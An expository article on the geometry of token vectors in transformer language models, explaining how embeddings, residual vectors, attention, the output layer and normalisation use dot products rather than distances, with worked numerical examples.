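# Whether token vectors in language models can be treated as points in a geometric space

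## What a token vector is, and what calling it a point assumes

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Because it works by arithmetic, it first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. The length of the vector varies from model to model. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* gives 4,096 numbers per word for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so people commonly describe a list of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and tokens as near to or far from one another in that space. How much of ordinary geometry applies to token vectors depends on what the model does with the numbers.

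### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers, or close relatives of transformers. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and each word is one token. Before the model runs, a fixed program called a tokeniser splits the text and gives each token an identifying number. "The" and "the" get different numbers because the capital makes them different tokens. Each number corresponds to one row of the embedding table, which the model learned in training, and that row is the token's embedding vector. GPT-2 and other older models then add a second vector that encodes the token's position. *Curved Inference* (2025) explains that models with rotary position embedding add no position vector at this stage, because they encode position inside the attention step. Their starting vector is therefore the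 embedding vector itself.

The model now holds five vectors, one per position, and every layer adds another vector to each. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made the residual stream the usual frame for analysing transformers.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. From each residual vector it computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. At the final "the", attention can bring in something about "cat" and "sat". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), works on each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni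 (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

Here h(l) is the residual vector at one position after l layers. In the usual design, the layer adds the attention output to this vector first, and the MLP works from the sum. Attention and the MLP each take a rescaled copy of the residual vector as input. *TIDE* (2026) describes the form common in Llama-style models, where a normalisation step called RMSNorm rescales the copy that goes into attention, and the model adds attention's output to the original, unscaled vector.

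After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and takes its dot product with each vector in an output table, which again has one vector per token in the vocabulary. The dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds up the products. The result is the token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to one. The vector at the final "the" gives the probabilities for the sixth word. The vectors at the other positions give predictions for words already in the text, which are useful in training.

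Several models from 2026 depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream of four parallel vectors, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer before the layer's output is added. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) also widens the stream to four branches but leaves them unmixed, and each layer takes a gated average of them as input. The same model looks up vectors for short runs of tokens in a further table, in addition to each token's own row. Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) replaces the fixed sum with selective retrieval from earlier layers, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes as a learned weighting over their outputs. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026), and their results do not transfer directly to models like these.

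### Three vectors that share a name

In the walk-through, "the vector for *the*" could mean three different objects. The embedding vector is the stored row that represents the token at the model's input. The residual vector is the running total at the token's position, and it changes at every layer. The output vector is the stored row the model uses to score *the* as a candidate for the next word.

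A token's embedding vector is the same in every sentence. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) distinguishes this initial embedding, which carries no context, from the residual stream, which gathers information from other tokens through attention. For GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that the token embedding has a constant length of about 3.1, while the contextual part of the residual stream grows from 6.3 near the bottom of the stack to 9.7 near the top. The contextual part also points somewhat against the embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35, so some of what the layers add cancels part of the embedding.

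Context affects a token's vector early in the model. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran 1,024 passages through each of six models and recorded the residual vector at the last position after every layer. They measured how close each vector was to its own passage's final-layer vector and to those of the other passages. After the first layer, it was already closer to its own than to the average alternative. This advantage shrank when the comparison was limited to passages ending in the same token, so part of it came from the last token alone. But it did not disappear, which suggests that the surrounding words had already contributed.

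By the last layer, the vector at the final "the" has become the basis for predicting a word such as "mat", so it is more accurate to call it the vector at that position than the vector of that token.

In some models, a token's embedding vector and output vector are identical because the model uses one table for both, an arrangement known as weight tying. GPT-2 and the small Qwen3 models do this. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models from 8 billion parameters upward use two separate tables. It also compares the two tables of an untied OLMo-1B model and finds an average cosine of 0.012 between a token's embedding vector and its output vector, which is close to a right angle. The low cosine alone doesn't show that the tables arrange tokens differently, because rotating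 one of two identical tables could also produce it. But the rotation that best aligned the tables raised the average only to 0.440, and the best linear map of any kind raised it to 0.574.

The tables differ because an embedding vector has to be useful to the layers above it, while an output vector has to separate the right next token from the wrong ones. When a model uses one table for both, the output role dominates. The shared table of a tied OLMo-1B resembled the untied model's output vectors (0.719 after the best linear map) more than its embedding vectors (0.525). A finding about "token geometry" in GPT-2, which also shares one table, may therefore be largely about output vectors.

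Residual vectors from the middle of the stack match neither table well. Lombardo and colleagues applied the output layer directly to them in two models of 32 billion parameters and recovered almost nothing of the eventual prediction until the last layers. When they added a learned correction for each layer, the top candidate after layer 1 matched the eventual prediction about 20% of the time. The early vectors therefore held information about the prediction, but in a form that applying the output layer directly does not reveal.

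### What each kind of structure adds

Calling any of these vectors a point adds no assumptions, since every list of numbers is a point. Describing points as near each other, between other points, in the same direction, or on a curve does. Mathematicians distinguish the structures that these descriptions rely on, and a claim can hold for one structure and fail for another.

The most basic structure is the vector space, in which vectors can be added together and multiplied by numbers. These operations are enough to define midpoints and straight lines. The line through a and b consists of all the vectors a + t(b − a), where t is any number. They also define subspaces, which are flat sets through zero, such as a line or a plane, where adding or scaling vectors always gives another vector in the set. A vector and all its positive multiples share a direction. Each layer of the model uses this structure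 when it adds its output to the residual stream. Word analogies such as king minus man plus woman can also be stated with only these operations. A vector space doesn't define length, however, so although 2a is twice a, there is no way to tell whether a is longer than b unless one is a multiple of the other.

An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors, which lets us define lengths and angles. The usual choice is the dot product. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, and the angle θ between two vectors follows from a·b = |a| |b| cos θ. Cosine similarity is cos θ, the dot product divided by both lengths. The dot product of a vector with a vector of length 1 gives the first vector's position along the second's direction, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes as the result of dropping a perpendicular.

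A metric is a rule for measuring distance between points. The distance must be zero only between a point and itself, must be the same in both directions, and must never be shorter by a detour than by the direct route. Euclidean distance, the length of a − b, is a metric defined by the inner product. Walking distance on a street grid is also a metric, but it doesn't come with a notion of angle. Papers call 1 minus the cosine similarity "cosine distance", but it fails the first requirement for vectors in general because it is zero between a vector and its double.

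A manifold is a set of points that, close up, looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. A circle and the surface of the Earth are examples. Small movements along a manifold can be described without a metric, but their lengths can't be measured without one. Because a vocabulary is finite, a token table is a set of isolated points. To say that the table lies on a manifold is to claim that a smooth shape runs through or near those points, which is also a claim about the gaps between them.

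A two-dimensional example is enough to show how these structures differ. Suppose the final vector after "The cat sat on the" is (2, 1), two steps right and one step up from zero, and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Output vector | Distance from (2, 1) | Angle with (2, 1) | Dot product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (2, 2) | 1.0 | 18° | 6 | 0.2% |
| rug | (4, 2) | 2.2 | 0° | 10 | 11.9% |
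| sofa | (6, 0) | 4.1 | 27° | 12 | 87.9% |

The output vector for "mat" is nearest to the hidden state, and the one for "rug" points in exactly the same direction as the hidden state. The vector for "sofa" is the farthest of the three and the worst aligned, but the model gives "sofa" almost all the probability because its vector is long.

Distance and angle can give different results in trained models as well. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Mudarisov and colleagues found stretches where the residual vector turned towards its final direction while its Euclidean distance from the final vector hardly changed. For example, if the final vector has length 1, a vector of length 0.5 at a cosine of 0.25 to it is at distance 1 from it. If that vector grows to length 0.8 and its cosine rises to 0.4, the distance is still 1, so a plot of distance alone would not show the change in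 direction.

The vector also doesn't travel in a straight line. The same work proves that if it moved straight to its endpoint, a rival final vector that had become farther away than the endpoint could never again be closer. But by cosine distance, rivals did become closer during the run.

### The map and the arrow

Most introductions compare the space of token vectors to a map. *Embeddings*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, places similar items close together and uses the distance between points to represent how similar the items are. It also notes that in static embeddings, such as those from the earlier system word2vec, each word has one fixed vector, so all its meanings share a single point. A transformer's embedding vectors have the same limit, but later layers can separate the meanings in the residual stream.

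The map assumes a metric, meaning a way to measure distance between tokens. The output layer takes dot products, which is how "sofa" got the highest score, and never measures distance. This is an objection to picturing prediction as the final vector travelling through the space until it arrives near some token, which the model then outputs. If the objection holds, a token is better pictured as an arrow from zero, with a direction and a length. Interpretability researchers largely talk this way already. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of that hypothesis to a 2022 formulation in which networks represent features of their input as directions. If all output vectors had the same length, distance, angle and dot product would rank the tokens identically, so the objection matters more the more the lengths differ.

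There are two rival explanations of why direction should matter so much. The first is normalisation, which gives attention and the MLP a rescaled copy of the residual vector, so two residual vectors that differ only in length produce practically the same input. The second is the training loss, which penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the token that actually came next. Turning the final vector towards that token's output vector reduces the loss by raising the token's logit above the others. If the second explanation is right, a transformer without any normalisation should also come to rely on direction.

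The loss account has theoretical support at the output. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Jiang and others in which softmax and the standard training loss favour linear structure, but they stress that it covers only the last layer. The loss also depends on length, since a longer final vector spreads the logits apart and makes the prediction more confident. And in a network without normalisation, a middle layer could respond to length. Normalisation is therefore the better explanation for residual vectors inside the stack. Neither account makes the length of the output vectors irrelevant, because the usual normalisation step acts on the residual vector and not on the output table.

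Treating the vectors as arrows instead of points does not settle which geometry is real. In the sketch, subtracting 4 from the first coordinate of all three output vectors lowers every logit by 8. The probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The same holds for any other final vector, since its three logits also shift by a common amount. But the distances from the final vector (2, 1) are now 4.1 for "mat", 2.2 for "rug" and 1.0 for "sofa", which reverses their order. The angles change too. The vector for "rug" pointed the same way as the final vector and is now at 63° to it.

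We can learn something about the model from a relation between vectors if changing that relation would change what the model computes. If the relation can change while every computation comes out the same, it is a product of how we plot the vectors. Which relations between the points does the model use?

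## How the network reads a vector: dot products, not distances

Attention, the MLP and the output layer each take a residual vector as input and start by computing its dot products with learned weights. None of them measures how far apart two vectors are. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, points out that, apart from normalisation, attention and the MLP interact directly with the residual vector only by multiplying it by weights. Each dot product is a single number, and the three components combine these numbers in different ways.

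### Attention

Let x be the residual vector at the current position and y the one at an earlier position. An attention head multiplies x by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and y by another learned matrix W_K to get a key. The score of the pair is the dot product of query and key:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = x′My, with M = W_Q′W_K

In x′My, the prime marks a transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Mathematicians call this expression a bilinear form because it is linear in each vector separately. The head divides the scores by a constant and applies a softmax across positions to get its attention weights.

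A two-dimensional example shows that an attention head's score is not a distance. Suppose the query is the first coordinate of x and the key is the second coordinate of y, so M = [[0,1],[0,0]]. For x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), the score is 1 with x as the query and y as the key, but 0 with the roles exchanged. A distance would be the same in both directions. The score is not a similarity in the everyday sense either, since x scores 0 with itself, which is lower than its score with y.

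This asymmetry is useful. If the first coordinate marks verbs that need a subject and the second marks nouns that could be one, the head can make a verb attend to its noun without also making nouns attend to verbs.

Some differences between vectors also have no effect on the head's scores. As queries, (1, 0) and (1, 50) get identical scores, although the points are 50 apart. Every head in a real model has many directions like this, because its queries contain far fewer numbers than the residual vectors. In the smallest GPT-2, a residual vector has 768 numbers and a head's query has 64, so x can change in at least 704 independent directions without changing the query. Each head also has its own M, so the same pair of vectors can score high in one head and low in another. In models with rotary position embedding, M also depends on the number of tokens between the two positions.

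### Neurons

A neuron in the MLP takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with its own weight vector w and adds a bias b. In the simplest design, called ReLU, the neuron outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary between these two cases is the set of vectors where w·x = −b. This set is a line in two dimensions and, in general, a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the whole space.

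With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the neuron is active wherever the first coordinate exceeds 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0) are only 0.2 apart but on opposite sides of the boundary, while (1.1, 0) and (100, 70) are far apart but on the same side. The neuron responds more strongly the further a point lies beyond the boundary, up to whatever limit the normalisation before the MLP puts on the vector's length. A neuron that measured distance would instead be active near some point and inactive further away.

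*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) illustrates the combined effect for a small network with 12 ReLU neurons and two-dimensional inputs. The neurons' 12 lines divide the plane into pieces, and the network is linear within each piece. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, so their neurons switch on gradually around the hyperplane, but the input to the activation function is still a dot product.

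Several neurons together can still detect a neighbourhood. For example, four neurons can mark the sides of a square, and a later neuron can respond only when a point is inside it. A network can therefore learn to compute something close to a distance, even though its architecture has no built-in distance operation.

### The output layer

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with output vectors cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 3), and the final state is (1, 0.5).

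| Token | Distance from the state | Cosine with the state | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 38% |
| dog | 2.69 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 62% |

"Cat" is the best match by both distance and cosine, but the model predicts "dog". The output vector for "dog" is three times as long as the one for "cat", which gives it a higher dot product despite its wider angle.

Distance gives the right answer after a correction, which follows from expanding a square. Write h for the final state, w for a token's output vector and b for its bias, if the output layer has one:

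|h − w|² = |h|² − 2h·w + |w|²

Solving for the logit gives

h·w + b = ½|h|² − ½(|h − w|² − |w|² − 2b)

The term ½|h|² is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their order. The top token is therefore the one with the smallest |h − w|² − |w|² − 2b, which is the squared distance minus the squared length of the output vector minus twice the bias. This is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for "cat" and 7.25 − 9 = −1.75 for "dog", so "dog" correctly comes first.

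If all output vectors have the same length and there are no biases, the correction is the same for every token, so the nearest token gets the highest score. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the identity correctly and states that the nearest-token rule needs equal lengths. But the definition that follows omits this condition and assigns each state to the nearest token in any model with tied tables and no bias. For the cat and dog vectors, that definition gives the wrong token.

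Trained models do not meet the condition. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against token frequency for an OLMo-1B model with separate embedding and output tables, early in its training. The lengths of the embedding vectors clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial values. The lengths of the output vectors had spread out. They increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the sample of text, then decreased for the most frequent tokens.

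### Cells without fixed centres

A Voronoi diagram divides a space into cells by assigning every point to its nearest centre, like a map that assigns each house to the closest post office. A power diagram, also called a Laguerre diagram, does the same after subtracting a fixed weight from each centre's squared distance, so increasing a centre's weight enlarges its cell. The output layer divides the space of final states into a power diagram with one cell per token.

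The boundary between two cells is the set of states where the two tokens' logits are equal. It is a hyperplane perpendicular to the difference between their output vectors. For "cat" and "dog", it is the line where the first coordinate is three times the second. The line halfway between the two vectors is parallel to it but four units to the left. The state (1, 0.5) lies between these two lines, so the nearest-token rule fails there.

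A cell is the set of states that give the same top token. For each other token, the states where the cell's token scores higher form a half-space. The cell is the overlap of these half-spaces, so it is convex, which means the straight line between any two states in the cell stays inside it. Without biases, all boundaries pass through zero and the cells are cones, so lengthening a state without changing its direction never changes the top token.

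*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) plots these cells on a flat slice through the final states of a half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model. The slice passes through the states for "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", which lie in the cells for "jumps", "www" and the comma, respectively.

The model determines the cells but not their centres. In the derivation above, the centre is the output vector w and the weight is |w|² + 2b. Ma and Wolfinger prove the same division with the centre at w/2 and the weight b + |w|²/4. Both are cases of a general rule: for any positive number s and any vector v, centres at sw + v with weights |sw + v|² + 2sb produce exactly the same cells. If s is very small, all the centres lie close to v, which can be anywhere. The distance from a state to a "token centre" is therefore meaningless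 until someone chooses s and v.

Adding the same vector c to every output vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every logit changes by the same amount, h·c, as in the earlier example with "mat", "rug" and "sofa". Here, adding (4, 0) turns "cat" into (5, 0) and "dog" into (4, 3). Both vectors now have length 5, and "dog" is now closer than "cat" to the state (1, 0.5), at a distance of 3.9 against 4.0, and now has the higher cosine.

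With two tokens, some shift always makes the vectors equal in length. With more tokens, the shift must satisfy one equation for every token after the first, but it has only as many adjustable numbers as the vectors have coordinates. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions gives 99,999 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which generally have no solution.

The same algebra applies to attention. For a fixed set of keys, the highest-scoring key is the one whose squared distance to the query, minus its squared length, is smallest. Ma and Wolfinger credit this description to a 2026 analysis by Su and Liu. In attention, though, the cells divide the space of queries, and they change with every text because the keys change.

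### One table or two

This geometry belongs to the output table. In a model with tied tables, the same rows also serve as embedding vectors, but feeding a token's own vector straight into the output layer may not return that token. For example, if "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and a third token has (2, 0), feeding in the vector for "cat" gives "cat" a logit of 1 and the third token a logit of 2.

Tying became common because it saves parameters and because it improved predictions in the recurrent networks that Press and Wolf tested in 2017. The saving matters most in small models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two tables hold over 73% of the parameters in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but only about 9% in one with 2.8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the families that still tie the two tables.

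In *onóna* (2026), a 142-million-parameter model with a separate output table finished with a loss 0.009 nats higher than the tied version, so separate tables don't always improve small models. The paper proposes a design with two tables, each used for both input and output. The input vector is the average of a token's two rows, and the output is a weighted mixture of two softmax distributions, one from each table. Each table has its own power diagram, but the regions where each token is most likely under the mixture don't generally match either diagram.

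Lopardo and colleagues argue that a shared table ends up resembling an output table because the training signal reaches the output table directly and is much stronger there early in training. In the OLMo-1B model with separate tables, the output vectors had an average cosine of about 0.56 with their starting values after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.87 for the embedding vectors. When they amplified the input side's signal while training a tied model, the bias towards the output role shrank, which supports their explanation.

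Predictions read from the input vectors were also further from the final predictions in the tied OLMo-1B than in the untied model. Even with a learned correction, the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, was 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one.

The freedom to add a common vector may also help explain why average cosines differ between embedding tables. Guha measured the cosines between embedding vectors in dozens of models and found a group in which the average was well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all models in this group tie their input and output tables. A component shared by all the output vectors doesn't affect the output probabilities, so using the table for output does nothing to remove it, and a large shared component raises every cosine. Guha leaves the cause open, and tying can't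 be the full explanation, because a few tied models have averages near zero and some untied models have averages well above it.

### Tokens that can never come first

Some arrangements of output vectors leave a token with no cell. For example, a third token, "pet", could have the output vector (0.5, 1.5), halfway between "cat" and "dog". In a model without biases, its logit is then always the average of the other two. The average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so "pet" can tie for the highest logit but never have the highest logit alone.

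The effect applies to the probabilities as well as the top choice. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the probability of "pet" is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". The model therefore can't split its prediction evenly between "cat" and "dog" alone. Whenever those two are equally likely, "pet" is just as likely, and each gets a third.

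The same argument applies to any token whose output vector is a weighted average of others. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) states it using the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the output vectors. For a token whose vector lies inside the hull, some token on the hull always has at least as high a probability.

A bias can make such a token rank first. If "pet" has a bias of 1 and the others have none, "pet" has the highest logit wherever the logits of "cat" and "dog" differ by less than 2. With the bias, its cell is a strip instead of a cone, so lengthening the state can move it out of the cell. The model therefore has to produce states of a suitable length for "pet" to rank first.

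Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched public models for unreachable tokens. Their fast method starts with a state equal to the token's own output vector. If another token scores higher, the method reflects the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. For tokens still unresolved, an exact method either finds a state where the token scores highest or proves that none exists with every coordinate between −100 and 100.

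They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models with biases and vectors of 512 numbers. The 427 distinct unreachable tokens were mostly single characters and tokeniser artefacts, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformer language models and found none.

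Unreachable tokens are rare in high dimensions. In a plane, a point is easily surrounded by others, but in hundreds of dimensions nearly every point is a corner of the hull. With 10,000 output vectors drawn at random, Grivas and colleagues expected no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. Even two dimensions are enough if all output vectors lie on a circle, because a state that points at one of them gives that token the highest logit. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove a stronger result in *Lost in Backpropagation*: with two dimensions, a model can also give the top token nearly the right probability in every context.

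Even if a token has a cell, training may not teach the model to reach it. Godey and Artzi trained transformers with 576-dimensional states on an artificial language in which each text repeats one random symbol. The models learned the pattern with 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate tested, although a solution exists and each symbol appeared about 300 times. They attribute this failure to the output layer, which passes back only a compressed version of the training signal. In five families of real models, the compression removed 95–99% of the signal's norm.

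An output layer needs more dimensions to predict several good candidates than to predict a single token. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer can get arbitrarily close to an even split over every set of k tokens only if the states have at least 2k dimensions. The "cat" and "dog" example shows the problem on a small scale, since both tokens had cells but "pet" prevented an even split between them.

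Even if every token has its own cell, every transformer has many sequences of tokens that it can't produce. Meyer and colleagues show this with a counting argument. A model computes with limited precision, so it can distinguish only a finite number of prompts of a given length, even if the prompts are arbitrary vectors and not real tokens. Each added output token multiplies the number of possible outputs by the vocabulary size. Past some length, there are more possible outputs than distinguishable prompts, so if the model always picks its top token, there are some outputs that no prompt can produce.

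### Concepts as regions

Ma and Wolfinger build a theory of meaning on the power diagram. They identify a concept with a cell, whereas much interpretability research identifies it with a direction or a single vector. In their theory, the concept "dog" is the set of final states for which "dog" is the top token, and a category such as "pet" is a union of cells. Any two cells lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane, which they offer as an explanation of why concepts look linear. But this separation follows from the form of the output layer alone and would hold even for random output vectors, so it is not evidence of how training arranged the vectors.

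Separating whole categories is a nontrivial test, because a union of cells need not be convex. Ma and Wolfinger trained simple classifiers in four models to separate words for animals from words for plants, and words for events from words for cognition. Their representation had the lowest error for events and cognition in all four models. For animals and plants it had the lowest error only in Phi-2, at 11.1% against 12.1% for the next best.

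The weights of the diagram probably do not explain these gains. The classifiers' input uses the quantity |c|² − ν, where c is the centre and ν is the weight. Substituting the theorem's values gives |w|²/4 − b − |w|²/4 = −b, which is zero for every token in a model without output biases.

The theory of hierarchy has a more serious problem. Cells in a power diagram don't overlap, so one can lie inside another only if it is empty. The theory's "domination score" is supposed to show that one concept includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". The score is the difference between the two weights minus the squared distance between the centres. According to a theorem, a positive score puts the second concept's cell inside the first's, which would make "dog" an unreachable token.

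The proof checks only the centre of the second cell, which isn't enough. Take "rug" = (4, 2) and "mat" = (2, 2) from the earlier example, without biases. Their centres are (2, 1) and (1, 1) and their weights are 5 and 2, so the score of "rug" over "mat" is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Yet at the state (−1, 1), the logit of "mat" is 0 and that of "rug" is −2, so "mat" still beats "rug" there.

The score also depends on the arbitrary common vector. Subtracting 4 from the first coordinate of every output vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the score from 2 to −2. In their experiments, Ma and Wolfinger subtract the average score against random tokens, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

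The score could still be a useful statistic, and some of its results are good. In Gemma-3-270M it recognised 95–98% of the members of the four categories. But in Gemma-2-2B it got 57% for animals, against 58% for a random baseline, and in Pythia-70M it got 45% for cognition, against 54% for the baseline. The score also beat a rival method, but only an approximate version of it, because the list of attributes that method needs was not public.

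For "Dogs", the score separated broader terms such as "Animals" from supposedly narrower ones, which distance alone could not do. But the narrower group included "furry" and "barking", which are not kinds of dog, so the score seems to capture association at least as much as inclusion.

Ma and Wolfinger also extend the cells to earlier layers with a method they call the Geometric Lens. It runs a residual vector from the middle of the stack through the remaining layers, restricting attention at each layer to the vector's own position, and labels the original vector with the top token at the end. For "The capital of France is", the top token around layers 20 to 25 of Phi-2 is "Paris" without a leading space. In later layers, it is the grammatically correct version with a space.

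They then tested the lens on prompts designed to mislead. In one, they told the models to imagine that Marseille and Lyon had swapped names, then asked which city has the Louvre. The models named one of the two irrelevant cities over 90% of the time. Applied to layer 20, the Geometric Lens recovered the right city in 31–56% of cases in Phi-2 and 6–50% in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the city. It matched or beat the two other lenses tested in every case, though sometimes it led the better one by only one percentage point.

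These results depend little on the power diagram, because the method only runs the later layers and takes the highest logit. The choice of layer 20 came from the earlier trials, and its relative depth differs between the models, since Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42. The lens also changes the network it is meant to explain, because the original model keeps using information from other positions after layer 20. Its output shows that the modified network can recover "Paris" from the vector. To find out whether the original model uses that information, researchers would have to alter the vector and check whether the answer changes, which Ma and Wolfinger leave to future work.

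## What normalisation does to a vector's length

Attention, the MLP and the output layer compute their dot products from a normalised copy of the residual vector, and the length of that copy doesn't depend on the length of the original. The original length still matters, but less directly than many descriptions of token vectors assume.

### The two formulas

Let x be a residual vector with d coordinates. RMSNorm, the version in Llama-style models, divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square:

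RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d) = |x|/√d

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x)

Here γ is a list of d learned numbers called gains, and ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so if all gains are 1, it becomes (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) is twice as long, so its root mean square is 7.07, and it also becomes (0.85, 1.13).

LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, first subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation σ:

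LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3. Subtracting the mean leaves (−2, −1, 3), and dividing by the standard deviation of 2.16 gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The vector (11, 12, 16) has mean 13, and subtracting it also leaves (−2, −1, 3), so the result is the same. RMSNorm would give different results for these two vectors, because they point 26° apart.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a vector's entries, which removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, ..., 1). For example, (1, 2, 6) is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, 3 × (1, 1, 1) and (−2, −1, 3), and subtracting the mean leaves only the second. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) calls the removed part the projection along the uniform vector. RMSNorm has no such special direction, so without its gains, rotating a vector before normalising it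 gives the same result as rotating it afterwards.

The division then moves every vector to a sphere of radius √d centred on zero. For LayerNorm, this sphere lies inside the flat set where the coordinates sum to zero, so in three dimensions it is only a circle. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. For example, gains of 2 and 0.5 turn RMSNorm's circle of radius 1.41 into an ellipse that reaches 2.83 along one axis and 0.71 along the other. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* that the gains usually start at 1, so the outputs lie on a sphere when training begins and generally leave it as the gains change. LayerNorm then adds a bias b, which shifts the whole ellipsoid.

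Two vectors with the same direction still come out identical, because the gains act after normalisation has removed the length. The one small exception comes from a tiny constant that both formulas include under the square root to prevent division by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that this constant makes vectors land slightly inside the sphere, though the effect is noticeable only for vectors that were very short before normalisation.

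### Why a longer final vector is not a more confident one

Many explanations treat the length of the final residual vector as a measure of confidence, on the grounds that a longer vector spreads the logits apart. Haim and McNamee (2026) do this in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, where they write the output as the softmax of the product of the output table and the final vector, and compare the vector's length to an inverse temperature.

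Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models they studied all have. The formula in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) includes it.

In the earlier example, "cat" = (1, 0) and "dog" = (0, 3). If the vector (1, 0.5) goes straight into the output layer, "dog" gets a probability of 62%, and doubling the vector raises this to 73%. If RMSNorm comes first, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) both become (1.26, 0.63), and "dog" gets 65% either way.

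A longer vector can even produce a less confident prediction. Suppose the space has a third coordinate, which is zero in both output vectors. After RMSNorm, the vector (1, 0.5, 0) gives "dog" a probability of 68%. The vector (1, 0.5, 5) is more than four times as long but gives "dog" only 54%. Normalisation fixes the length, so a large third coordinate shrinks the two that affect the logits.

A model with a final normalisation therefore controls its confidence by changing the vector's direction. A longer normalised vector does spread the logits further apart, but its length depends only on the original vector's direction, because the gains scale some coordinates more than others.

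In other designs, a vector's length can affect the prediction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes a transformer that stores the length of each residual vector as a separate number. Its layers work only on the direction. At the end, the model computes the cosine similarity of that direction with each token's vector and multiplies the results by the stored length, so doubling the length sharpens the prediction.

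### Long vectors are harder to turn

In an ordinary transformer, length matters when a layer adds its output to the residual stream. The layer computes this output from the normalised copy, so it adds the same update to a short vector as to a long one that points the same way. Suppose the update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the residual vector. It turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7°, but one of length 100 by 0.57°. The next layer takes the direction as input, so the same update has about a tenth of the effect on the longer vector.

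Adding updates also tends to lengthen the vector. By Pythagoras, an update u perpendicular to the vector h changes its squared length from |h|² to |h|² + |u|², so 99 such updates of length 1 take a vector from length 1 to length 10. Updates that point partly along the vector lengthen it faster. The vector avoids growing only if updates point sufficiently against it, which Figliolia and Millidge consider unlikely to happen layer after layer.

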